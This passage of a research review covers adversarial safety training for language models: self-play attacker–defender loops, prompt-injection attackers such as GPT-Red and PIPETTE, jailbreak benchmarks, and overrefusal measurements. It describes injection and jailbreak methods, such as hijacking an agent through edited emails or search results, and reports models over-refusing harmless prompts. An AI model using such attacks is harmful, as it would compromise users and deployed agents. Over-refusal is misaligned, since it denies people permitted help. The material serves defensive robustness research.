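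Evidence from three studies of reasoning is also mixed. In *Ladders of Thought* (2026), easy-to-hard order beat random order, and hard-to-easy did worst. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) found no consistent advantage over random order across several datasets and model families. In *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026), neither easy-to-hard nor hard-to-easy order matched an even mixture overall, and each favoured the difficulty it ended on. If safety training works the same way, an easy-to-hard curriculum could improve a model's responses to difficult requests but worsen its responses to simple ones.

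An older result on image classifiers may explain some of the disagreement. Wu (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, tested thousands of orderings and found that gradually adding images to the training pool in random order worked at least as well as adding them from easy to hard. Easy-to-hard order helped only when training time was short or the data was noisy. Safety preferences are often noisy, as the cleaning of the two public datasets showed. Lin and colleagues also found that a 70-billion-parameter model labelled difficult pairs less accurately than easy ones. A curriculum might therefore help mainly by postponing the mislabelled pairs.

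Noise can also make reference updates risky. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) points out that a model trained on wrong preferences passes on its errors when it becomes the next reference, and later rounds can amplify them. Starting with the cleanest pairs would give the second stage a better reference, so testing the order and the updates separately would understate their combined value.

### From preference pairs to attacks

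Staged-Competence isn't adversarial training, because no attack runs during training. The harmful requests are fixed, and jailbreaks appear only in the final tests. A pair of safe and unsafe answers counts as difficult if the model's first answer resembled the unsafe one, not if an attack got past the model's defences. The models started without safety training, so their first answers were usually harmful. A safe answer that discusses the topic will tend to resemble a harmful answer more than a short refusal does, so the difficulty score may partly sort pairs by the style of the safe answer.

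Developers would normally start with a model that already refuses most harmful requests. When Kumar and colleagues repeated the training on the original safety-trained versions, there was little left to improve. The largest change on any benchmark was a fall from 6.7% to 3.8% for Llama 3, in a single run. They report no jailbreak tests on these models, although such tests would make an improvement easier to see.

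Separate evidence for increasing attack strength gradually comes from Ding's image classifier, which could learn from very strong attacks only that way. The hard examples in the preference data didn't prevent models from learning, since models trained with standard DPO in random order ranked the safe answer first on 84% to 89% of held-out pairs. A gradual increase may matter more for attacks the model can't otherwise learn from than for pairs it can learn in any order.

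Staged-Competence also scores difficulty only once, so by the third stage the order is based on an outdated version of the model. A trainer could make the schedule adaptive by attacking the current model at each stage boundary and re-sorting the remaining prompts by how often the attacks succeed. *Ladders of Thought* gives some reason to try this, since a curriculum that adapted to the model beat every fixed order in that paper. Rescoring would not change the attacks themselves, whereas in self-play the attacker learns as the defender improves.

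## How do red-teaming loops set difficulty when attacker and defender train together?

In a red-teaming loop, an attacker model sets the difficulty as it learns to beat a defender model that is learning to resist it, so nobody has to rank the examples in advance. Once the defender withstands one kind of attack, the attacker stops earning rewards for it and has to find another, so the attacks tend to get harder as the defender improves. In the comparisons published so far, this usually makes models more robust than training on fixed attacks does. But each side has to win some of the time for both to keep learning, and attackers often end up repeating a few kinds of attack.

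### How the loop works

The largest published loop trained GPT-Red, an attacker that OpenAI built mainly to find prompt injections (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, *GPT-Red*, 2026). Each round gives the defender an ordinary task, such as a web search, and the attacker a goal, such as getting the defender to leak private data. The attacker may edit one piece of outside content that the defender will read, such as a search result or an email. An automatic check withholds the reward if the attack breaks the rules, for example by changing text that a real attacker couldn't reach. Otherwise the attacker earns a reward for achieving its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the original task. Reinforcement learning then makes both models more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward.

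Rewarding the defender for completing the task rules out the easiest defence, which is to stop working whenever something looks suspicious.

The loop adjusts attack strength both across training, as the attacker becomes more skilled, and within each round. Before submitting an attack, the attacker can test drafts on the defender and revise them. An easy example may take one draft and a difficult one many, so the number of queries varies by example without anyone setting it. Wallace and colleagues compared independent attempts with successive revisions, using an attacker with fixed weights and the same number of queries for each. Revising succeeded more often, especially when the attacker had many queries.

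### Groups of eight attempts

Several of these loops use group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which a model makes a group of attempts at the same task and learns from how their rewards compare. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, trained both an attacker and a defender this way. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, attempt $i$ gets the advantage

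$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all the rewards in a group are the same, every advantage is set to zero.

Suppose the attacker writes eight attacks for one harmful request and earns 1 for each success and 0 for each failure.

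| Successes out of eight | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

If all eight attacks in a group fail, or all eight succeed, the attacker learns nothing because no attack scored better than the others. If only one succeeds, the update pushes the attacker strongly towards that attack. The defender's rewards are the reverse of the attacker's, so it also learns nothing when all eight results are the same.

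GRPO therefore selects examples by difficulty as a side effect. If each attack succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that a group of eight contains both successes and failures is $1-p^8-(1-p)^8$. This is 99% when $p=0.5$, 83% when $p=0.2$, and 0.8% when $p=0.001$. Requests that the attacker nearly always wins or loses have little influence on training until one side improves. Gupta and colleagues also left out prompts that always or never succeeded, but they checked only once, whereas GRPO in effect rechecks each request every time it comes up.

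This selection can't make a request useful if attacks on it almost never succeed. When one attack in a thousand succeeds, doubling the group from 8 to 16 attempts raises the chance of a mixed result only from 0.8% to 1.6%. Bullwinkel and colleagues made ties rarer by having a judge model score each answer from 0 to 1. But because the formula divides by the standard deviation, eight scores between 0.01 and 0.02 can produce advantages as large as eight scores spread between 0.1 and 0.9. The attacker will then learn from those small differences even if they are only noise in the judge's scores.

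*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) measured how often groups of attacks carried a signal when a 14-billion-parameter Qwen attacker trained against a much smaller Phi-4 defender, with 16 attacks per request. Early in training, about 4% of attacks succeeded and 39% of groups had mixed results. By the end, those figures had risen to about 40% and 89%. If every request were equally difficult, those success rates would give mixed results in about 50% of groups at first and nearly 100% at the end. The shortfall suggests that, even late in training, the attacker always won on some requests and always lost on others.

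The tenfold rise in success also shows that a loop doesn't hold difficulty at any particular level. It rewards the attacker for winning as often as possible, not half the time, so the balance depends on how fast each side learns. Tava updated the attacker twice for every defender update, and the attacker gained the advantage.

### Frozen attackers and self-play

A trainer could avoid training an attacker by prompting an existing model to write the attacks. Wallace and colleagues compared this with self-play on tasks where a user message tries to override the developer's instructions. The attackers started from an internal model that OpenAI had trained to be helpful without refusing, and the defender was a smaller GPT-5 model. Two attackers had fixed weights, and only one of them could query the defender. The third learned through self-play. Training against the self-play attacker improved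 the defender fastest and made it the most robust on held-out tests.

This is the most direct evidence that training the attacker too helps, since the second attacker could already adapt its drafts to the defender. But the comparison doesn't include an attacker that finished training before the defender started, so it isn't clear whether the benefit comes from the attacker's skill or from the two models learning at the same time. Training the attacker also takes extra compute, which a trainer could instead use for more queries by a frozen attacker.

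The researchers also paired attackers and defenders from different points in the self-play run. Later attackers did better against almost every version of the defender, including early ones, so the attacker had not forgotten how to beat earlier defenders. When they trained only the attacker against a fixed defender, it learned to beat that defender but did worse against others and was more likely to settle on one style of attack.

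Self-play against a single defender often ended the same way in early experiments. The team therefore trained the attacker against many defenders of varying strength, which gave it an incentive to probe each one for weaknesses. In a run with nine frozen defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on the other eight, as you would expect if the attacker had learned to tailor its attacks.

OpenAI built the final version of GPT-Red from GPT-5.5 and trained it against OpenAI models up to and including GPT-5.5. The run took about as much compute as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), after training it found working injections against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios from a public competition, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. Some of that lead comes from querying the defender. Without queries, GPT-5.5 did about as well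 as the humans, and with them it did much better.

### GPT-5.6 after training on GPT-Red's attacks

OpenAI finished training GPT-Red in self-play against defenders that did not include GPT-5.6, then used it to write attacks for GPT-5.6's reinforcement learning. The results therefore show the value of training on a strong attacker's output more than that of training both sides at once.

Wallace and colleagues measured each attack's strength by its average success over several trials against a defender model. They trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of the attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out one dataset from each area, such as web search, and all coding-agent tasks. GPT-5.6's robustness on the held-out sets ranged from just over 50% to 89%. Labelling and scoring errors keep any model from reaching 100% on some of these tests.

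Protection clearly carried over to stronger attacks, but this doesn't show that the weaker half is better for training. OpenAI did not compare GPT-5.6 with a model trained on the stronger half or on both, and it may have split the attacks only to get a hard test. Both halves also came from the same attacker, so they may share many weaknesses that a different attacker would avoid.

In a separate exercise, GPT-Red wrote new attacks against each model for the competition's scenarios, which OpenAI had kept out of training. Its success rate fell with each new model and was below 4% for GPT-5.6. That rate is an average over attempts, so it can't be compared with the 84% of scenarios in which GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 at least once. GPT-Red succeeded against the largest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.05% of the time on direct injections, where the attack comes in a chat message.

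GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so these results might partly reflect familiarity with that one attacker. OpenAI also replayed attacks that people had written for the competition. GPT-5.6 resisted all of them, though the grader wrongly marked one as a success. This is reassuring, but the people who wrote those attacks could not adapt them to GPT-5.6 because they had not seen it, so an adaptive attack by skilled people would be a harder test.

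The improvement also depended on the type of attack. GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks that seek forbidden content, attacks that use images and attacks that develop over several messages. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 91% of known injections in search results and the output of other software, up from 70% for GPT-5.4. In jailbreak tests, however, Sol did only about as well as GPT-5.5. OpenAI later reported that GPT-6 Astra was much more robust to jailbreaks than Sol and credited new robustness training methods.

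OpenAI gives too little information to judge whether GPT-5.6 refuses more harmless requests. It designed tests for overrefusal and reports that normal capabilities were unaffected, but neither the announcement nor the research paper gives a refusal rate. OpenAI acknowledges in the system card that new cybersecurity safeguards can interfere with harmless use. Those safeguards include classifiers that monitor the model as it runs, so user complaints wouldn't show whether robustness training was the cause.

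With prompt injection, overrefusal can also mean ignoring instructions that the user wants followed. A defender that learns to ignore every instruction in outside content will resist the attacks, but it may fail when a user asks it to follow the steps in an email. GPT-Red's training rewards the defender for finishing its task, which helps only if some tasks require following such instructions.

### Self-play against fixed attacks

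Self-RedTeam is a smaller loop in which one model is both attacker and defender. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*. The model starts with plain requests, half harmful and half harmless. As the attacker, it rewrites each one to disguise a harmful request or make a harmless one look suspicious. It then answers the rewritten request as the defender. In both roles, it can reason privately before it writes.

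The defender is rewarded for giving a safe answer, and also for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The attacker is rewarded when the defender gets these wrong, including when it refuses a harmless request, so a defender that refuses everything loses on the harmless half of the requests. A further reward encourages the attacker to keep harmful requests harmful and harmless ones harmless.

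Liu and colleagues prove that the defender would answer every prompt safely if the game reached a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. They assume that a refusal scores zero and an unsafe answer scores below zero. A defender can always refuse, so at equilibrium its average score can't be below zero. If some prompt produced an unsafe answer, the attacker would use that prompt every time and push the average below zero, which can't happen at equilibrium.

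The proof assumes that the attacker can find the worst possible prompt and that the judge never makes mistakes. Training can stabilize even when neither condition holds. An attacker that uses only one kind of attack will stop succeeding once the defender learns to resist that kind, however many other weaknesses the defender still has.

Liu and colleagues compared self-play with reinforcement learning on a fixed set of attacks. They ran each method with and without extra training on ordinary conversations. The table gives the results for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model as percentages. DAN is a collection of jailbreaks that people shared online. The chat score is the share of answers that a judge preferred to GPT-4o's, adjusted for length.

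| Training | ASR, WildJailbreak | ASR, WildGuard | ASR, DAN | Attack-like harmless prompts refused | Chat score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2 | 16.9 | 21.7 | 0.8 | 36.9 |
| Fixed attacks | 51.4 | 9.4 | 12.2 | 1.7 | 22.5 |
| Self-play | 27.2 | 5.4 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 21.0 |
| Fixed attacks and conversations | 50.5 | 12.2 | 10.4 | 1.2 | 35.5 |
| Self-play and conversations | 37.2 | 8.0 | 10.6 | 3.1 | 38.1 |

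Without the conversations, self-play roughly halved attack success on WildJailbreak and cut it by two-thirds on DAN, compared with fixed attacks, but both models became much worse at ordinary chat. Adding conversations restored the chat score but removed some of the protection, and self-play no longer had an advantage on DAN. Self-play also led to slightly more refusals of harmless prompts in both comparisons. Most developers would need the version with conversations, so self-play's smaller advantage there is more relevant.

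Fixed attacks quickly stopped being useful. The defender trained on them soon gave almost no harmful answers in training, but it did worse than the self-play defender on other benchmarks. Some of the difference may come from self-play using about 50% more training samples. The baseline also had no new attacks, whereas OpenAI's frozen attackers could keep writing them. The two experiments support each other, but Self-RedTeam's results alone don't show that the attacker has to learn.

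### Rewards for harmless requests

Bullwinkel and colleagues train the attacker and defender as separate models, alternating between them every ten steps. On harmful requests, the defender's reward falls as its answer becomes more useful to the attacker. On harmless requests, its reward rises when the answer is relevant and detailed. A defender that refused everything would therefore score well on harmful requests and badly on harmless ones.

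Under GRPO, a reward for helpfulness is better at preventing over-refusal than at reversing it. Suppose a helpful answer to a harmless request earns 1 and a refusal earns 0. If the defender refuses once in eight tries, training pushes strongly against that refusal. But if it already refuses all eight times, the rewards are identical and give it no push to recover. Trainers therefore need to watch refusals from the start.

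The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen defender trained against attackers of two sizes. All figures are percentages.

| Attacker in training | ASR, HarmBench | ASR, WildJailbreak | ASR, DAN | Attack-like harmless prompts refused | XSTest safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 85.9 | 39.3 | 0.8 | 4.4 |
| Qwen 7B | 8.1 | 31.7 | 25.7 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Qwen 14B | 4.7 | 21.2 | 24.0 | 11.2 | 6.4 |

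The larger attacker produced a safer defender, though a more successful attacker doesn't always do so. That defender also refused 11.2% of harmless prompts that resemble attacks, 14 times the original rate. XSTest barely detected this increase, as in the WildJailbreak experiments. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that their training preserves compliance, and when they later tested which parts of the method matter, they measured overrefusal only with XSTest.

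The harmless training requests may explain the difference between the two tests. They were plain, while the attacker disguised the harmful ones, so the defender could earn rewards by refusing anything that looked disguised. Self-RedTeam's attacker disguises both kinds, which removes that shortcut. The 14-billion-parameter Self-RedTeam model refused only 3.1% of attack-like harmless prompts, although it was also larger and trained with a different method.

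Self-RedTeam's rewards don't always prevent overrefusal. When Liu and colleagues removed the private reasoning from the Llama 3.1 8B version, the model complied with only 52.8% of attack-like harmless prompts. With reasoning and conversations, it complied with 93.6%. They also trained the same Llama model with latent adversarial training, and its compliance with XSTest's safe prompts fell from 92.4% to 0.4%. Since that method is sensitive to its settings, a better-tuned version might refuse fewer safe prompts.

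The loops are hard to rank against each other. Bullwinkel and colleagues list Self-RedTeam's compliance on XSTest as 82.8% for the 7B Qwen model, a figure they took from another group's paper, while Liu and colleagues report 96.0% for their own model of that size. The gap probably reflects different versions or tests, and it is larger than most of the differences between methods.

*TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) discourages refusal even on harmful requests. The defender earns −1 for an unsafe answer, 0 for a bare refusal and +1 for a safe answer that offers useful guidance. After ten rounds of training, attack success against a 14-billion-parameter Qwen defender fell from 31.5% to 4.6% on one jailbreak benchmark. The model's scores on reasoning and instruction following hardly changed, but those tests don't measure overrefusal.

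A third model, the evaluator, sets the defender's reward and also learns during the loop. The smallest evaluator, with 4 billion parameters, improved only from 48% to 56% accuracy at telling the three kinds of answer apart. With so many errors, the loop could train the defender to earn high rewards from the evaluator instead of making it safer. The 14-billion-parameter evaluator started at 97% accuracy.

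### Too few early rewards

At the start of training, refusing a clumsy attack is much easier than inventing a good one. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that if neither side had any earlier training, the defender soon dominated, so they trained the attacker alone before starting the loop. When they skipped this step, attack success against the finished defender, averaged over three runs, was 7.1% instead of 4.9% on HarmBench and 32.1% instead of 21.8% on WildJailbreak. The WildJailbreak results varied so much between runs that the difference there could be chance, but attack success was higher on all four safety tests when the step was skipped.

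Some attackers also train first against deliberately weakened targets because successes against a normal model are too rare to learn from, as in *Jailbreak-R1* by Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025).

### Attackers that repeat themselves

Once an attacker finds a tactic that works reliably, training puts little pressure on it to find another. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, an attacker trained against a fixed defender used the same tactic in 86.3% of its attacks. With self-play, no tactic made up more than 30%, because the defender learned to resist whichever one the attacker relied on.

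Tan and colleagues separated the effect of a changing defender from the effect of penalizing attacks that resemble earlier ones. The table shows the attacks' diversity score (higher means more varied) and their success rates against a weakly defended model and a well-defended one.

| Defender in training | Penalty for repetition | Diversity | ASR, weak target (%) | ASR, strong target (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
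| Learns | Yes | 0.588 | 85.4 | 6.6 |
| Learns | No | 0.514 | 90.9 | 6.0 |
| Fixed | Yes | 0.156 | 95.1 | 2.8 |
| Fixed | No | 0.004 | 98.2 | 0.2 |

Training the defender alongside the attacker kept the attacks far more varied than the penalty did. With neither, the attacker wrote almost the same attack every time, which worked on the weak target 98.2% of the time but almost never on the strong one. Success against one easy defender is therefore a poor sign that an attacker will provide useful training data. In another experiment, attackers trained against several kinds of model did better against all three test models than an attacker trained against only one.

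Training the defender alongside the attacker slows the loss of variety in attacks but doesn't always prevent it. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their attacker settled on a narrow set of framings even though the defender kept changing. They suggest this is why the defender remained weak against DAN, whose jailbreaks look different. Two methods that encourage more varied word choices did not solve the problem. An attacker can reword the same strategy, so the researchers recommend rewarding new strategies instead.

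Tava reproduced the loss of variety in three runs. In each, the trained attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests, and Tava measured how much the attacks differed in meaning. Variety rose at first in two of the runs, but by the end all three attackers had kept between 61% and 63% of their original variety. Meanwhile, their success on the first try against the original defender had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points, so a trainer who monitored only attack success would have missed the loss. Tava decided when to stop after seeing some of the results, so the figures may slightly overstate the loss, but the three runs agree closely.

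Tava's defenders showed little sign of overrefusal. Their refusal rates on harmless prompts rose by 3.6, 0 and 1.8 percentage points, or two, zero and one extra refusals on a test of only 56 prompts. The prompts were also ordinary instructions, which even an overcautious model would usually answer.

### Defenders that forget

When the attacker moves on to a new trick, the defender stops practising against the old one. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *DACE* that this makes the attacker's repetition worse, because a narrow attacker trains a narrow defender and can then return to attacks that used to work. They address both problems. For the attacker, they divide attacks into 120 types, one for each combination of 12 kinds of harm and 10 styles, and give a bonus for types that have been rare so far. The attacker has to state which type it is using, so rewording an attack doesn't earn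 the bonus, although a false label might.

For the defender, they keep a pool of attacks that have worked and mix some of them with new ones. Each attack has a count of successes $s$ and failures $f$, from which they estimate the chance that it still works:

$$\hat p=\frac{1+s}{2+s+f}$$

A new attack enters the pool with one success, which gives it an estimated success rate of 67%. If the defender resists it next time, the estimate falls to 50%, and a second failure lowers it to 40%. The counts also shrink by a tenth each round, so older results matter less. The method mostly replays attacks that probably still work but sometimes rechecks uncertain ones. This is another way to select examples by the defender's current weaknesses, and unlike a single pass-or-fail result, it accounts for how much evidence there is about each attack.

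However, their measure of forgetting can miss cases where the defender learns to resist an attack and then forgets, because it compares the attack's current success rate only with its rate when the attacker first used it. Suppose an attack worked 80% of the time at first, fell to 5% after training and later climbed back to 70%. The defender has forgotten most of what it learned, but the measure shows an improvement of 10 points. Comparing the attack's current rate with its lowest rate since first use would detect the forgetting.

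The replay pool has a similar weakness. It drops an attack once the estimate is below 45% and the counts add up to more than two, which can happen after the defender resists it twice. The pool will then miss that attack if the defender becomes vulnerable to it again. Occasionally retesting a small random sample of dropped attacks would catch some of these cases and take little compute.

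## What protects against kinds of attack not seen in training?

A model trained against the same attack over and over is unprepared for other kinds, and people who attack it after release will use methods that nobody included in its training. More variety in the training attacks seems to help more against these new methods than a higher success rate. But varied attacks are useful only if they work, and the methods that add variety often make the attacks stronger too. Few of the resulting defences have been tested against an attacker who knew how they worked.

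### Success in training and robustness afterwards

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a more successful attacker produces a more robust defender. It studied prompt injections that arrive in outside content, such as an email that an agent reads while working for a user. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train two existing attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Each of the 560 training cases paired a user's task with an attacker's goal. The researchers collected all the injections that worked and trained the defenders on them.

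They then tested the defenders on 40 pairs from another benchmark, AgentDojo, using three attacks not seen in training. ChatInject uses prewritten text formatted like a chat. The other two, TAP and a genetic search, have a language model revise an injection up to about 250 times against the defended model. The table gives the highest of the three success rates. "RL" defenders were rewarded for finishing the user's task without obeying the injection, while "imitation" defenders copied what the original model did when there was no injection. The last row is for the attacker that He and colleagues developed.

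| Attacker in training | Qwen3: pairs beaten in training (%) | Qwen3: highest ASR, RL (%) | Qwen3: highest ASR, imitation (%) | Llama: pairs beaten in training (%) | Llama: highest ASR, RL (%) | Llama: highest ASR, imitation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer | 33.39 | 27.5 | 15.0 | 25.18 | 25.0 | 15.0 |
| PISmith | 68.75 | 47.5 | 12.5 | 27.32 | 27.5 | 20.0 |
| PIPETTE | 70.54 | 20.0 | 2.5 | 41.07 | 10.0 | 5.0 |

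PISmith beat twice as many pairs as RL-Hammer when attacking Qwen3, but the RL defender trained on PISmith's injections was much weaker than the one trained on RL-Hammer's (47.5% against 27.5%, a difference of eight pairs out of 40). The other three comparisons between the two attackers differ by one or two pairs, and one of them favours PISmith. The study therefore shows that an attacker's success in training is a poor guide to the defender's robustness, but it does not show that greater success makes the defender worse.

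Attack success rates are low after imitation training partly because the agents became less capable. After imitation training on RL-Hammer's injections, Llama completed 15.5% of ordinary tasks, down from 40.2%. An agent that rarely finishes the user's task may also be unable to carry out the attacker's.

### A reward for new strategies

He and colleagues think PISmith and RL-Hammer reuse a few strategies on more and more tasks. Both methods encourage varied wording, which also did not stop Bullwinkel and colleagues' attacker from repeating its strategies. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) found that attackers trained by reinforcement learning, even when rewarded for novelty, either lose variety or fail to find effective attacks (*Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*).

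PIPETTE's attacker earns a reward for new strategies instead. Whenever an injection works, a small language model describes how it diverts the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. The method converts these descriptions to vectors and finds 32 recurring components, each of which represents a strategy, such as pretending that the user's task is already finished. For each new injection, another model rates how fully the most relevant components explain it. The rating becomes a score $E$ between 0 and 1, and the extra reward is

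$$r_{\text{new}} = s\,(1-E)$$

where $s$ is 1 if the injection works and 0 if it fails. A working injection with a score of 0.25 earns 0.75, one that known strategies fully explain earns nothing, and so does a failed one, however original. This reward has half the weight of the ordinary reward for success. Every 25 steps, the method rebuilds the components to include new strategies. It also keeps the old descriptions, so the attacker can't collect the reward again by returning to an earlier trick.

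Training on these injections gave the most robust defender in all four settings. The strategies that PIPETTE found also explained the unseen ChatInject attacks better than RL-Hammer's did, with an average score of about 0.60 on Qwen3 compared with 0.20. This comparison is weaker evidence because the same scoring method produces both the attacker's reward and these scores, and the researchers haven't checked its ratings against human judgement.

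The new reward may not explain the whole improvement. PIPETTE's attacker trained on 12 pairs per step, while the other two trained on four, so its injections may cover more varied tasks as well as more strategies. Training the same attacker without the extra reward would show how much the reward contributes.

### PIPETTE's defender

The full method also trains the defender differently, first teaching it to check, before it acts, whether the latest outside content contains instructions and whether each planned action serves the user's task. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for making these checks and for finishing the task without obeying the injection.

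A single reward for the whole task can't tell the defender which of its words led to a failure. During training, however, the developer knows which text is the injection. The method therefore calculates the probability of each token $y_j$ that the defender wrote under two extra instructions, one to ignore the injection ($z^+$) and one to follow it ($z^-$):

$$r(y_j)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_j\mid H,z^+,y_{<j})}{\pi_\theta(y_j\mid H,z^-,y_{<j})}$$

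Here $H$ is everything the agent has read and done so far, and $y_{<j}$ is what it has written in the current step. A token with a probability of 60% under the first instruction and 20% under the second scores $\log 3$, or about 1.1. Training favours tokens that score above the batch average, which lets the defender learn to avoid the injection without learning to abandon the task.

This training has little effect on performance on ordinary tasks. Across four models, the number of tasks completed changed by at most three out of 97, and the largest change was an improvement, from 61.9% to 64.9% on Qwen3 4B. When trained with only the reward for the whole task, the same model fell to 59.8%. During TAP attacks, though, the share of the user's tasks that a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model completed fell from 97.5% before training to 87.5% afterwards.

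The genetic search was the most successful attack that revised its injections. Training with PIPETTE reduced the search's success rate from 17.5% to 2.5% on Llama, from 70% to 5% on the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, and from 92.5% to 10% on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The search succeeded 30% of the time against SecOPD, an earlier defence for the same Qwen model.

### Combining rewritten prompts with continuous attacks

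For jailbreaks, a simple way to add variety is to train on two unlike attacks. Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025), in *MixAT*, had a language model rewrite harmful requests using 40 persuasion strategies, then ran a continuous attack on the embeddings of the rewritten prompts. In the notation of the min-max objective, the permitted alterations of a prompt $x$ become

$$\{\,x'+\delta \;:\; x'\in R(x),\ \lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\epsilon\,\}$$

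where $R(x)$ is the set of rewritten versions. About half the batches use rewritten prompts and the rest use plain ones. A variant called DualAT uses the same two ingredients but never applies both to the same prompt.

The table shows results for Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, as percentages. "Any attack" is the share of 40 harmful requests on which at least one test attack succeeded, including several attacks not shown in the table.

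| Training attack | GCG | PAIR | TAP | Any attack | XSTest safe prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 97.5 | 85.0 | 100.0 | 98.8 |
| Continuous (CAT) | 12.5 | 55.0 | 27.5 | 67.5 | 50.0 |
| Rewritten prompts | 55.0 | 15.0 | 5.0 | 77.5 | 94.0 |
| Both, on separate prompts (DualAT) | 10.0 | 15.0 | 10.0 | 22.5 | 47.2 |
| Both, on the same prompt (MixAT) | 12.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.0 | 74.0 |
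| MixAT plus GCG | 2.5 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 56.4 |

Each kind of adversarial training protects mainly against attacks that resemble the ones used in training. Training on continuous attacks protected well against GCG but poorly against PAIR, and training on rewritten prompts did the reverse. In these tests, GCG never succeeded against R2D2, which was trained on GCG, but 65% of the persuasive rewrites did.

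Most of MixAT's gain comes from using both kinds of attack. DualAT already cuts the "any attack" rate from 67.5% to 22.5%, and with the attacks combined on one prompt, they succeed on only three fewer requests out of 40. Combining them has a clearer advantage on harmless prompts, where MixAT answers 74.0% and DualAT 47.2%. Overrefusal is still a serious problem for other models, though, as Llama 3 8B's compliance with XSTest's safe prompts fell from 98% to 40% after MixAT training.

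Updating the attacks during training also lowered the "any attack" rate. It was 25% when Dékány and colleagues generated attacks as the model changed, and 52.5% when they generated them all in advance against the original Llama 3 model.

### Natural prompts that training missed

MixAT looks much weaker against a kind of attack its developers didn't test. Hu and colleagues tested the Llama 3 version trained on rewritten prompts, continuous attacks and GCG. For 77% of harmful requests, at least one of 1,024 prompts from a text generator succeeded, while MixAT's developers had reported an "any attack" rate of 15%. The two rates aren't directly comparable because the requests, judges and number of attempts differed. But in Hu and colleagues' tests, GCG and PAIR still succeeded no more than 4% of the time.

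Hu and colleagues attribute such failures to a gap between the training prompts and the much wider range of natural language. Continuous training searches thoroughly around each harmful prompt, but it starts from a small set of them. A model can learn to refuse a harmful request with an elaborate suffix and still answer the same request in the past tense or in another language.

Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), uses a diffusion language model to write more prompts. Ordinary language models write from left to right, but a diffusion model can fill gaps anywhere in a text, so the researchers gave it a harmful answer and had it fill in a prompt that could have led to it. For each of 100 harmful behaviours, they generated 1,000 prompts, tried them on the target model and kept the 16 that worked best. They then ran a continuous attack on each one, with no limit on the radius.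 The attack strength was the same for every prompt, at 20 steps for Llama 3 8B and 40 for Qwen2.5 14B.

A theorem gives some support for using generated prompts. If the loss stays between $-M$ and $M$, the average losses $\mathcal{R}$ on natural and generated prompts satisfy

$$|\mathcal{R}_{\text{natural}}-\mathcal{R}_{\text{generated}}|\le 2M\tau$$

where $\tau$ measures how much the two kinds of prompt differ, from 0 if they have the same distribution to 1 if they have nothing in common. A trainer can't calculate $\tau$, because nobody knows the true distribution of harmful prompts. The theorem also concerns the average prompt, while an attacker looks for the worst one.

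The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B as percentages. Best-of-N tries 1,000 versions of a request, randomly scrambling the letters within words and changing capitals and other characters.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Generated prompts | Any attack | XSTest safe prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 30 | 99 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 |
| CAT | 4 | 13 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 |
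| MixAT plus GCG | 4 | 3 | 2 | 77 | 77 | 45.6 |
| Generated prompts only | 20 | 13 | 88 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 |
| DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 |

DAT is by far the most robust in the "any attack" column, but nearly all of that lead comes from generated prompts. It trained on this kind of attack, although the harmful requests in the test were new. Against GCG, PAIR and Best-of-N, DAT does about as well as CAT or MixAT. Natural variety by itself gives limited protection. The model in the fourth row, which trained on generated prompts without the continuous attack, still failed on 88% of requests under Best-of-N.

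Two further experiments help separate the effect of the number of training prompts from that of their effectiveness. Generated test prompts succeeded on 54% of requests after training with one generated prompt per behaviour, and on 22% after training with 16. Replacing the 16 most effective prompts with the 16 least effective of the 1,000 raised the rate to 61%, so training with one effective prompt was slightly better than training with 16 ineffective ones. The least effective prompts may also be garbled or off topic, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of attack strength.

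Hu and colleagues plotted robustness against compliance with XSTest's safe prompts while varying the number of attack steps and the weight of the loss that preserves normal behaviour. DAT was more robust than CAT and MixAT at similar levels of compliance. However, the plot shows robustness only to generated prompts, which favours DAT. It also doesn't show the effect of adding steps alone, because both settings vary.

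### Looking for many failures at once

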